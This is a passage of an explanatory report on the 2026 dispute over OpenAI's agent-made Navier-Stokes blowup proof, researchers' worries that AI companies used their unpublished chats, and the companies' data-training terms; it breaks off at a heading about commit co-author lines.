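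He and Córdoba construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. Together, the layers form what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", whose velocity blows up. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, if each wave in a series is half as high and half as long as the one before, the heights add up to a finite total. But the waves are all equally steep, so the combined slope is infinite where they all rise together.

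By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's proof, cites much more work by them and their collaborators, including a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity and a 2024 paper on fluid seeping through a porous material, this time with a smooth source.

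Buckmaster and Alpöge extended this programme by proving blowup with smooth forcing for the porous-media equation, the Boussinesq equations (which describe flows driven by differences in density) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. They also believed they had a proof for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking it. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and expert on these equations, called their work "a remarkable achievement" and saw no obstacle in principle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes itself, according to *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' compilation of public posts about the dispute.

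### A rumour, 10,000 agents and two announcements

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively. Buckmaster describes it as a personal collaboration in which neither employer took part, and says he paid for his group's tools from his research funds. The dates below come from the two sides' own accounts.

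| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The pair obtain blowup with smooth forcing for Boussinesq and Euler | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | Lean confirms the proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems and launches its agents | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee | Bubeck, of OpenAI |
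| 3 September | Buckmaster e-mails an OpenAI mathematician about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Lean confirms that proof, and Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's papers and a statement just before midnight | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | OpenAI |

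OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. The company also gave them easier problems, including one on the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and found that an unforced flow can blow up, which is a stronger result than the pair's, which had a force.

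OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at the same rate, although OpenAI used a different model whose costs are unknown.

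### Two accounts of the calls

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, was on both calls on 6 September, but Alpöge wasn't on either. Bubeck gave his version two days later in a post on X, which TNW reported in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

| Subject | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | OpenAI first claimed very little, but a whole team had tried several approaches | Staff directed the agents but had no research-level expertise in fluids |
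| Offers of credit | Publish Euler a day before OpenAI's proof, or write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge | Publish first, with OpenAI suggesting the pair for the prize, or have Buckmaster lead a rewrite of its proof |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove him from his own work |
| Buckmaster's career | He heard a threat when Bubeck asked why he would ruin it | Bubeck apologises for a very poor choice of words and says he withdrew them at once |

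OpenAI's published account largely supports Buckmaster on human input. People chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, reassigned the agents and circulated their best ideas. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". That may be true of the mathematics, but it leaves out a lot of work people did to manage the agents. The picture Buckmaster got at the start, that the model had simply been given the problem statement, was incomplete.

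Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of Alpöge's authorship conflict less than they seem to. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own papers, but Buckmaster describes the second offer as being for a paper presenting OpenAI's proof. Bubeck acknowledges saying of that paper that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof.

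OpenAI was reasonably concerned about showing internal technology to a competitor's employee, but it could have addressed that by writing its own paper and crediting both men for the earlier work. Offering authorship to only one of them was bound to look like an attempt to separate them, especially as Bubeck had promised both the academic accolades in his first message. Alpöge later wrote that he hadn't cared about authorship of the Navier–Stokes step. He also wrote that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper, but nobody else had confirmed this offer when eChai Ventures compiled the posts.

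The remark about Buckmaster's career came after he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. Bubeck says he was facing "a litany of slander" and asked why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. Bubeck has apologised for the wording, so nobody disputes that he said something of the kind. Buckmaster also reports that the next reply ended with "then I don't have to be nice", which is harder to take as concern for Buckmaster. TNW could not verify either side's account of the private conversations.

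### Did anyone look up the sessions?

In his statement, Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know what its model had done or whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone. He later read OpenAI's announcement and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to try to scoop that customer, but he still had no direct evidence that OpenAI had done so.

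OpenAI could have defended itself most directly by opening the record of Buckmaster's Codex sessions, which he says held all the drafts for the project. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. OpenAI presumably has records that could support these claims, but outsiders cannot check them.

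Bubeck's first message to Alpöge is better evidence, because he wrote it before the argument began. He offered the pair priority for solving Navier–Stokes, and he says he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved only Euler. Anyone who had read the drafts would have known that. It would have been strange for him to pretend not to know, since that meant offering the pair credit for more than they had done. Bubeck, at least, had probably not seen the drafts.

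### Did OpenAI train on them?

A model can also learn from a session without anyone looking at it. Buckmaster says he asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions and got no answer. Two days later, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

The dates don't rule this out. OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August, almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, and gave its agents a further-trained version during the search. Buckmaster took this as an open admission that the company had used training data from after his discovery. But OpenAI gave only the date when training began, and it could have collected the data before the discovery.

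On 11 September an OpenAI spokesperson went much further than the first statement, telling Australia's ABC "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer asked why the statement covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now be categorical when it hadn't been able to rule this out before.

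The two statements could both be true. OpenAI may have found that the newest user data in the model was more than two months old. If so, nothing from the breakthrough of 15 August could have reached the model through Buckmaster's prompts, which would rule out the most serious version of the suspicion. But the pair had worked together for most of a year. By Buckmaster's account, they spent much of it studying the literature and improving earlier results, eventually including the porous-media equation with smooth forcing. Some of that work may be in older sessions that OpenAI's statement doesn't cover. The statement also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, so it wouldn't cover any sessions that Alpöge ran under his own account.

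De-identification would have removed Buckmaster's name from a draft but not its equations. According to TNW, settling the question would require knowing which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI's terms allowed training on that data.

Even if older sessions were used in training, they may have had little effect. If they came to 100 million tokens, they would make up one part in 100,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set, the minimum size OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra. A model is unlikely to memorise a draft it saw once. It might become slightly more inclined to try smooth forcing, but OpenAI says it had told some of its agents to work on the forced problem anyway.

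OpenAI also defends itself by saying that "our proofs differ significantly". At a press briefing, Bubeck said that the model had solved Euler by completely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). The difference is therefore good evidence that the agents solved Euler independently, but weaker evidence that they solved Navier–Stokes independently.

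After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked more like another Euler proof the two of them had than the one they had published. If that other proof was in Codex, comparing OpenAI's proof with the published papers isn't enough to settle the dispute.

This resemblance also has an innocent explanation. Alpöge joked that they had nicknamed the other proof's starting formula "smooth criminale", probably after William Criminale, who co-wrote a 1986 paper on exact wave-like solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* also cites that paper, so it is evidently useful for this problem, and both teams could have found it independently. Alpöge did not accuse OpenAI of copying, and gave it "props" for admitting what it couldn't rule out.

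### What OpenAI could learn from the rumour

The rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem helped OpenAI, because it prompted the company to start its own attempt. Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI had heard the rumour and was curious whether its own models could do the same.

Knowing that someone has solved a problem is valuable even without the solution. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million and a company thinks it has a one-in-fifty chance of success. It should expect to spend $250 million per problem solved. If the company hears a rumour that convinces it today's models can solve the problem, and it raises its estimate to one in two, the expected cost falls to $10 million. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it.

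It is much less clear whether OpenAI also learned which method to use. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour, but none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. He was told that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and another famous conjecture "true". For Navier–Stokes, that would mean flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what the pair were trying to show. A company that believed the rumour would have concentrated on statements A and B.

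Other reports suggest that more had leaked. Buckmaster says Alpöge received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". He thought it unfair, though, to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's sessions. He didn't name a source in that post, and his account conflicts with OpenAI's claim that it covered every variant of the problem from the start.

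OpenAI may also have learned something useful while its agents were working. On 3 September Buckmaster e-mailed one of its mathematicians to say that the rumour was probably about him and that he and Alpöge would soon publish work in the area. He specialises in fluids, so anyone who read the e-mail could guess which Millennium problem was involved. The recipient asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing power.

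If the Euler agents began at the first launch, their 50 hours ended that same evening or later. OpenAI says it then concentrated on Navier–Stokes because they had succeeded, but the e-mail could have encouraged the same decision. The company doesn't give the date it realised whom the rumour was about. Its prompts to the agents would show whether anyone steered them towards the forced problem after 3 September. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of them. Buckmaster says he saw one and later learned that OpenAI staff had used Codex to write it.

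OpenAI harmed the pair by starting work because of a rumour, though doing so wasn't theft. They had wanted weeks to make the machine-written proofs readable, but they published in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI could have asked him what he had before committing 10,000 agents, or waited for him to publish. With a human rival, as in Chu's example, the pair would probably have had time to make the proofs readable.

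### The method was already public

Buckmaster found the forced approach suspicious because almost nobody else he knew was working on it, and he didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. His suspicion was understandable, since most specialists had been using other methods. But forced flows are part of the official problem, in statements C and D, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing on them for years. OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet, so they didn't need the pair's drafts to find the approach, though the drafts might have made it look more promising.

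The only possible source of help that OpenAI's paper documents is earlier work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which it cites as references 6 to 8. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), issued on 10 September, the European Mathematical Society wrote that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum". It follows a strategy closely related to the one the three had suggested. The society celebrated the result as a milestone but objected that OpenAI had used a model closed to nearly everyone else, which it considered a major problem for open science and equal opportunity.

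OpenAI gave less credit in its publicity than in its paper. Its web announcement congratulates Buckmaster and Alpöge, but neither the announcement nor OpenAI's post on X names Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Readers who saw only the announcement would have thought the history of the problem jumped from 1934 to 2000 and then to OpenAI. Fournier-Facio had made a similar complaint about the non-sofic group a month earlier.

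Buckmaster gave the two men much more prominent credit. He wrote that the ideas behind his approach were theirs, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. The offers on 6 September were about how to divide the honours among OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge, and no published account mentions an offer to the two men who had devised the method.

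Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to solve the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. They had come close to a solution without AI, and Córdoba liked to joke that he didn't need AI because "I have Luis".

### Where the dispute stands

The mathematics is no longer in doubt. Lean checked OpenAI's proof, and other mathematicians soon began building on it. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) used it to construct, near any given smooth flow, another flow that starts from the same velocity but blows up. In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) showed that a suitable starting flow can blow up under a force as weak as one likes, though the result doesn't cover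 zero force.

The two sides also mostly agree on who solved what first. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and the pair have not published a proof of the full Navier–Stokes problem. The company says it doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize. A group of Fields medallists has since objected to AI companies' pursuit of famous problems in general, but that objection wouldn't settle what the two sides owe each other in this case.

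The disagreement over the pair's data is unresolved. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reported on 13 September that no evidence proved that their private work had trained the model. OpenAI's latest public answer appears to be the one it gave ABC two days earlier, which does not explain Buckmaster's older sessions. The company could publish its dated prompts to the agents, and Buckmaster could say which plan and privacy settings he used. Someone independent would have to examine OpenAI's training data to find out whether his older drafts were used to train the model.

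## Researchers who shared unpublished drafts, and what the terms of service allow

Before Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had used his sessions, another mathematician, Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, had asked the same about his own. He did so in August 2026, after the company announced the non-sofic group that Astra constructed with the help of his published work. In late September Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, raised a similar question about Anthropic and a new enzyme system. Thom and Rodríguez Mestre had each discussed unpublished research with a company's AI before that company announced a result in his field. Neither has proof that the company used that research. Whether the company was allowed to use it depends mostly on each man's plan and settings.

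### Thom's e-mail and OpenAI's one-line reply

For months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT to work on what he calls the expander matching problem and on extensions of his work with Gábor Kun. Astra's proof also matches up expanders, the tightly connected pieces from Kun's theorem, so the private chats seem to have covered mathematics close to the proof's new step. Thom doesn't appear to have claimed that they had found that step themselves.

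Soon after the announcement, he e-mailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether the chats had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process", according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, which quotes his posts at length. The log of the model's work on the proof should show whether it looked up a chat, but would not show whether OpenAI had trained it on the chats beforehand.

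Sellke replied in one sentence: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." A few weeks later, in the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified user data had helped improve its models. Thom noticed that Sellke's answer to him had contained no such caveat. In posts on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, he called the answer misleading and, looking back, "plainly dishonest".

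That accusation goes further than the evidence. Sellke may have checked which user data went into the model and found that Thom's chats weren't there. Or he may have been thinking only of direct access, as Thom suspects, and answered too quickly. But he gave a categorical answer to a two-part question without saying how he knew, so Thom has good reason to ask. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work*, says that OpenAI didn't respond promptly to The Verge either.

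Thom is suspicious mainly because of the approach Astra took. Most specialists thought that methods from quantum games were more promising than the ones he and Kun used, so he wondered how the model had arrived at the less popular methods. But the papers Astra built on were public. A mathematician with one career has to choose the most promising approach, while a company can have its agents try the unpopular ones too. An idea that appears in Astra's proof and in Thom's chats but in no publication would be much stronger evidence. Thom is well placed to look for one if he still has the chats.

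On 29 June, just a month before the result came out, he turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats. The change covers only new conversations. OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts by default, so if he used one, his earlier chats were probably eligible, though that doesn't mean the company selected them.

Thom also objects to de-identification as a safeguard. He wrote that it "may remove a name" but "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". In a field as small as his, another specialist might even guess whose idea it was.

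A model could also benefit from a chat without memorising the user's argument. A company could turn the user's question into a training exercise, as model developers do with old bug reports. By practising on it, the model would get better at the user's problem without seeing the user's attempted solution. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses research chats this way.

### The enzymes from Copenhagen

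Anthropic announced its discovery of a new enzyme system on 23 September 2026 as an early result from a life-sciences group it had formed that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), researchers had set around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database.

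Claude found that the genes for some reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, lie near repeated DNA sequences. Similar repeats first drew biologists' attention to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named its discovery "array-associated reverse transcriptases" but doesn't yet know what the system does.

A few days later, Mestre, a doctoral student in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying related enzymes since 2022. They had used Claude for research tasks over the past few years and given it unpublished material. He saw a clear overlap between the announcement and his group's work, in both the repeats near the enzymes and the molecules associated with them. 张 (2026) reports in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* that Mestre couldn't tell whether his work had influenced the discovery and had no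 evidence that Anthropic had used it directly.

Pharyngula's *The intellectual pick-pocket* (2026), a less restrained blog post from the same week, imagines a guest who joins a lab, sees its data, helps its members write up their results and then suddenly publishes a grand paper. A human guest would remember what he had seen, but Claude doesn't normally carry information from one customer's session into another's. The comparison therefore works only if Anthropic trained on the group's sessions or gave its agents access to them, and nobody has shown that it did either.

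Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing the same biological finding, though the model may have learned things that Anthropic's staff didn't know. It said Claude's particular contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belong to a larger system. This is a narrower claim to novelty than the headline "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system", since others may already have known about the enzymes themselves. Anthropic also said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts.

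The overlap is weaker evidence here than it would be in mathematics, because the repeats exist in nature and any two groups that examine the same stretch of DNA will find them. Knowing why the agents looked at these enzymes, among the many thousands in the database, would be more informative. "High-level direction" could mean asking for anything unusual, or telling the agents to look near reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's prompts would show which. If a staff member chose the enzymes, it would also matter where that person got the idea.

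### What evidence would settle it

An investigator would first check which plan the researcher's account was on, whether and when training was switched on, and whether anyone had clicked a feedback button. Thom and Mestre could supply most of this information. If all the sessions were on a business plan that excluded training, and nobody had sent feedback, the company should have had no permission to train on those sessions.

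OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs of the discovery, which should contain the prompts, the files the agents opened and the searches they ran. The companies could show these logs to an outsider without revealing how they train their models. The outsider could then determine whether the agents had direct access to anyone's chats.

The company would then have to search its training data. De-identification makes this harder, because a search for Thom's name would find nothing even if his chats were there, so he would have to provide the text. Searching for any run of, say, 13 identical words would find copied passages, but the company would also have to search for passages with similar meanings, because it may have reworded the chats or turned them into exercises. The investigator would need to know what the company means by "de-identified data" and which datasets each version of the model was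 trained on.

Finding the chats would prove that the company trained on them, but not that they helped the model find the proof. To test that, the company could give the same problem to a version of the model trained without the chats. If that version found the proof about as often, the chats probably made little difference. This test would be expensive, especially if no suitable earlier version exists.

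Someone outside the company would need to check, under a promise of confidentiality, because neither man has much reason to accept another unexplained denial. A researcher can't do this alone. She could put an invented theorem in a chat and ask next year's model about it, but models rarely memorise a passage they saw once, so the model's failure to recognise the theorem would prove very little.

### Mossel's argument about originality

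Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the same difficulty affects every claim that a language model has discovered something. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) points out that a model can produce the same proof by reasoning or by rewording somebody else's. Telling which it did requires knowing whether the training data contained something very similar, and only the company can check. Mossel concludes that current claims of machine reasoning do not meet Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.

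He also describes how credit can disappear without anyone lying. A user asks the model whether a result is new, and it replies that it searched and found nothing. The user then publishes the result as a discovery, sincerely believing it is one, and the model claims no credit.

Mossel wants the company to publish four things for any discovery credited to an AI: the code that trained the model, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and answers. The record should include other chats if the model carries notes between them. He considers the training data the most important item and says no major commercial model comes with it, although IBM has released the data for its Granite models. He would also like to know about failed attempts, since a company that reports only its successes makes its model look better than it is.

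His conclusion is a little too strong. Anyone can refute a claim of originality by finding an earlier publication, as Stephen Miller did for one step of Astra's sphere-packing proof. Specialists have looked for a non-sofic group for more than 25 years, so a finished construction is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the literature. But outsiders can't test whether the model had help from *unpublished* work, which is what Thom and Mestre want to know.

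Mossel's remedy would also create a problem for these researchers, because anyone could read their drafts if a company trained on private chats and then published all its training data. To avoid this, the company would have to leave private chats out of training, or keep them unpublished and let an auditor search them on researchers' behalf.

Mossel used Claude and Gemini to write the paper, and in a footnote he forbids anyone to train AI on it. He evidently finds the tools useful, even if he objects to how companies make them.

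### What the companies may do with a coding session

The table gives the standard terms for most users. A university's contract may differ, and the companies often change their terms.

| Plan | Training by default | How long the company keeps sessions | Exceptions | Changes since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal (ChatGPT and Codex) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation; de-identified copies and security or legal needs can outlast deletion | A court order to preserve deleted chats ended in September 2025 |
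| OpenAI, business and API | No, unless the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days for API logs; some organisations set their own period | Security and legal needs | The same order ended for the business customers it covered |
| Anthropic, personal (including Claude Code) | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on | Up to five years with training on, about 30 days with it off | Feedback, and sessions flagged for safety review | Training on ordinary sessions began with the terms announced in August 2025 |
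| Anthropic, business and API | No, unless the customer opts in | Usually 7 to 30 days | Feedback, safety review, and 30-day storage for the strongest models | The 30-day rule arrived in June 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | No single fixed period | Feedback and security | Training began on 24 April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot, business | No | Not kept for prompts in the editor, 28 days for most other uses | Feedback and security | The April change doesn't apply |

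("API" means direct access to a model for a customer's own software.)

In less than a year, Anthropic and GitHub both started using personal customers' sessions to train models unless they opt out, as OpenAI already did. A professor with the most expensive individual subscription is still on a personal plan, and may have much less protection than a student using the university's account. GitHub's rule can also cover code from a private project while the user is working on it with Copilot.

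The feedback exception is easy to trigger by accident. Somebody who has opted out may click thumbs-down because an answer is wrong, not realising that the company can then use the whole conversation. The company needs the conversation to understand the complaint, but it could ask for permission when the user clicks.

### Anthropic's reply and its own terms

In 2024 Anthropic could have given Mestre the same reply without qualification. Willison (2024) quotes the company as saying that it did not train its generative models on user-submitted data without explicit permission, and that it had not yet trained them on any user-submitted data.

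On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new consumer terms. Free, Pro and Max users had to choose whether to allow training on their chats and Claude Code sessions, and the switch in the notice was set to "on" by default. The change covered new conversations and old ones that a user reopened. Even if a user refuses, the terms allow Anthropic to train on sessions the user sends as feedback, and on sessions flagged for safety review if the purpose is to detect harm, enforce its rules or advance safety research.

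Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow their use, so the claim that Anthropic doesn't train on user transcripts is wrong as a general statement about Claude. It could still be true of the model that found the enzymes, or of Mestre's sessions, and the company may have meant one of these. If so, Anthropic could name the model and say whether it had checked his account.

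OpenAI's reply to Thom has the same fault. Each company's other public statements don't support its flat denial, and a narrower denial might have been both true and more convincing.

If Mestre's group used a business plan, Anthropic's terms excluded training by default and he has much less to worry about. If the group used personal accounts with the setting on, the terms allowed Anthropic to train on anything it shared after the change, including drafts. Mestre's complaint would then be about whether a company should compete with customers whose work it has learned from.

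### One draft on two plans

Suppose a doctoral student in virology keeps an unpublished draft in the same folder on her laptop as the program that draws her graphs. In January she opens Claude Code in that folder, on a personal Pro plan, and asks it to fix a graph. The agent reads the draft to find out what the graph should show. The text goes to Anthropic's servers as part of the prompt, although she never pasted it in or mentioned it.

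She accepted the training setting with the new terms and hasn't changed it, so Anthropic may keep the session for up to five years and train on a de-identified copy. In March she reads about the setting and turns it off. Anthropic won't train on her new sessions, and it should leave the January session out of future training. But it doesn't remove her data from models it has already trained or from training runs already under way.

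In April she gives an answer a thumbs-down, which lets Anthropic use that session. In May a passage about how a virus enters cells sets off an automatic safety check, which is more likely to happen to a virologist than to a group theorist. Under this exception, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years and use it in safety work if it appears to break the company's rules, even if the check flagged it by mistake.

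If she had used her university's business plan, the agent would still have read the draft and sent it to Anthropic. But under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic would process any personal data in the session on the university's behalf. The standard business terms don't allow Anthropic to train on the session unless the university agrees or somebody sends feedback. Anthropic would normally delete her January session within about a month. However, the university's administrators may be able to read the session, which could matter if she is in a dispute with her supervisor.

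Some organisations pay for a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic normally stores nothing after answering. In June 2026 it made an exception for its strongest models. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps every prompt and answer from Claude Fable 5 and its sibling models for 30 days, even for these customers, and that the day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its staff not to use it for work. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on these records and to log any human access to them.

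Anthropic later offered businesses a way to keep the records in cloud storage they control. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* points out that Anthropic still reads the data there. For the student, this would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic's own storage, but the company could still read her draft.

She can also lose the protection of the business plan without noticing if she signs in with her personal account on a university computer, because the personal terms then apply. Her own settings also can't prevent training on the draft if her co-author puts it into a chatbot that trains on what it receives.

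### Learning about a field without training on it

By analysing many researchers' conversations together, a company might see which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which lines of work seem close to a breakthrough. It could do this without training on the conversations or reading any single one closely. Tom Howarth raised this possibility in Science on 20 October 2026, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026).

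Companies already analyse conversations in bulk for other purposes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's free plan for academic researchers. According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a tool sorted the messages by task so that the researchers didn't have to read them all. More than two-thirds of the scientists had used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, so the messages must include many unpublished ideas. The study was about how scientists use AI, but the same kind of tool could sort messages by research problem.

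Anthropic studies Claude conversations with a system called Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question about the conversations, a model answers it for each one, and the system groups similar answers. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes how outside researchers asked questions about three samples of about 250,000 conversations each, one of them from Claude Code. The researchers received only the grouped results, not the transcripts. The samples came from personal plans and excluded business customers. Anthropic says its staff checked every group for privacy problems before sharing it.

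Those safeguards seem adequate for a published study. Suppose ten specialists hold 3,000 conversations about their problem, out of a billion on the whole service. A random sample of 250,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of those conversations. A tool that also leaves out groups with very few users would hide the specialists even if the sample included a handful of their conversations.

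But a company can search all its records and ask a much narrower question than an outside researcher would, so its search could find all 3,000 conversations. A one-line summary saying that several users had nearly solved the problem would tell the company's own mathematicians where to direct their agents, even if it didn't name or quote anyone. The Navier–Stokes rumour had much the same effect on OpenAI. Ten people who keep returning to an unusual problem don't have the anonymity of ordinary users, whose questions resemble those of millions of others.

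Nobody has shown that a company has used its records to pick research targets, and Howarth didn't suggest that this explains either Thom's case or Mestre's. The worry is that the usual promises may not forbid it. A contract can rule out training but still let the company analyse de-identified or grouped data, so a university that wants to prevent such analysis has to ask for a separate ban.

### Local models and other precautions

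A researcher can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on her own computer. Her draft then never reaches an AI company, as long as the program she uses to run the model doesn't send it anywhere. Small models now run on a good laptop, but they are much weaker than the best hosted ones, and larger open-weight models need expensive hardware. Even the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading companies' models, which matters if a rival is using one of them.

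Some scientists still use commercial tools but share less with them. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, told reporters that she now uses AI only to check code for errors. She first replaces parameter and variable names with generic labels so that the code doesn't reveal her experiment. This is sensible for a short script, but it wouldn't have helped Thom, because the structure of a mathematical argument is the idea, and renaming the variables doesn't hide it.

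Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist at the University of Auckland, has a lab policy that forbids students to upload protected information to commercial language models and advises them not to use the models for any part of their research. He thinks it is very risky to hand over intellectual property without knowing what the company will do with it. The policy protects the lab's ideas but may leave its students slower than their competitors, most of whom will probably keep using AI.

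Researchers who never use a chatbot can still have their unpublished work exposed by others who do. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. If a referee uploads a paper, its author can't control the settings on the referee's account. Reviewers of grant applications could expose ideas at an even earlier stage, and funders including the Wellcome Trust have banned them from uploading confidential applications. David Krueger, who founded the AI non-profit Evitable, warns that neither opting out nor avoiding the systems entirely guarantees safety.

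Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, expects AI to overtake researchers repeatedly even if it never sees their private data, because it can work out so much from published work. 张 reports that OpenAI declined to comment on his prediction and Anthropic didn't respond. If Irving is right, researchers who keep their drafts private will have one less reason to suspect a company, but the company could still finish before them.

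Dated records can help in either case, and a researcher should keep them somewhere she controls, outside the AI company's platform. She could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of her draft, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about its contents. If she later releases the draft, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that she had that exact text when she published the fingerprint. This would help her show that she had the idea first, though not that the company got it from her.

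## Who is named as the author of work done with AI

A researcher who can prove she had an idea first still needs her name on the published result, because hiring committees look at publications. Some people who work with AI complain that the company that made the tool gets credit for work they directed. Programmers can see a small example of this whenever an agent saves its changes.

### The co-author line in a commit

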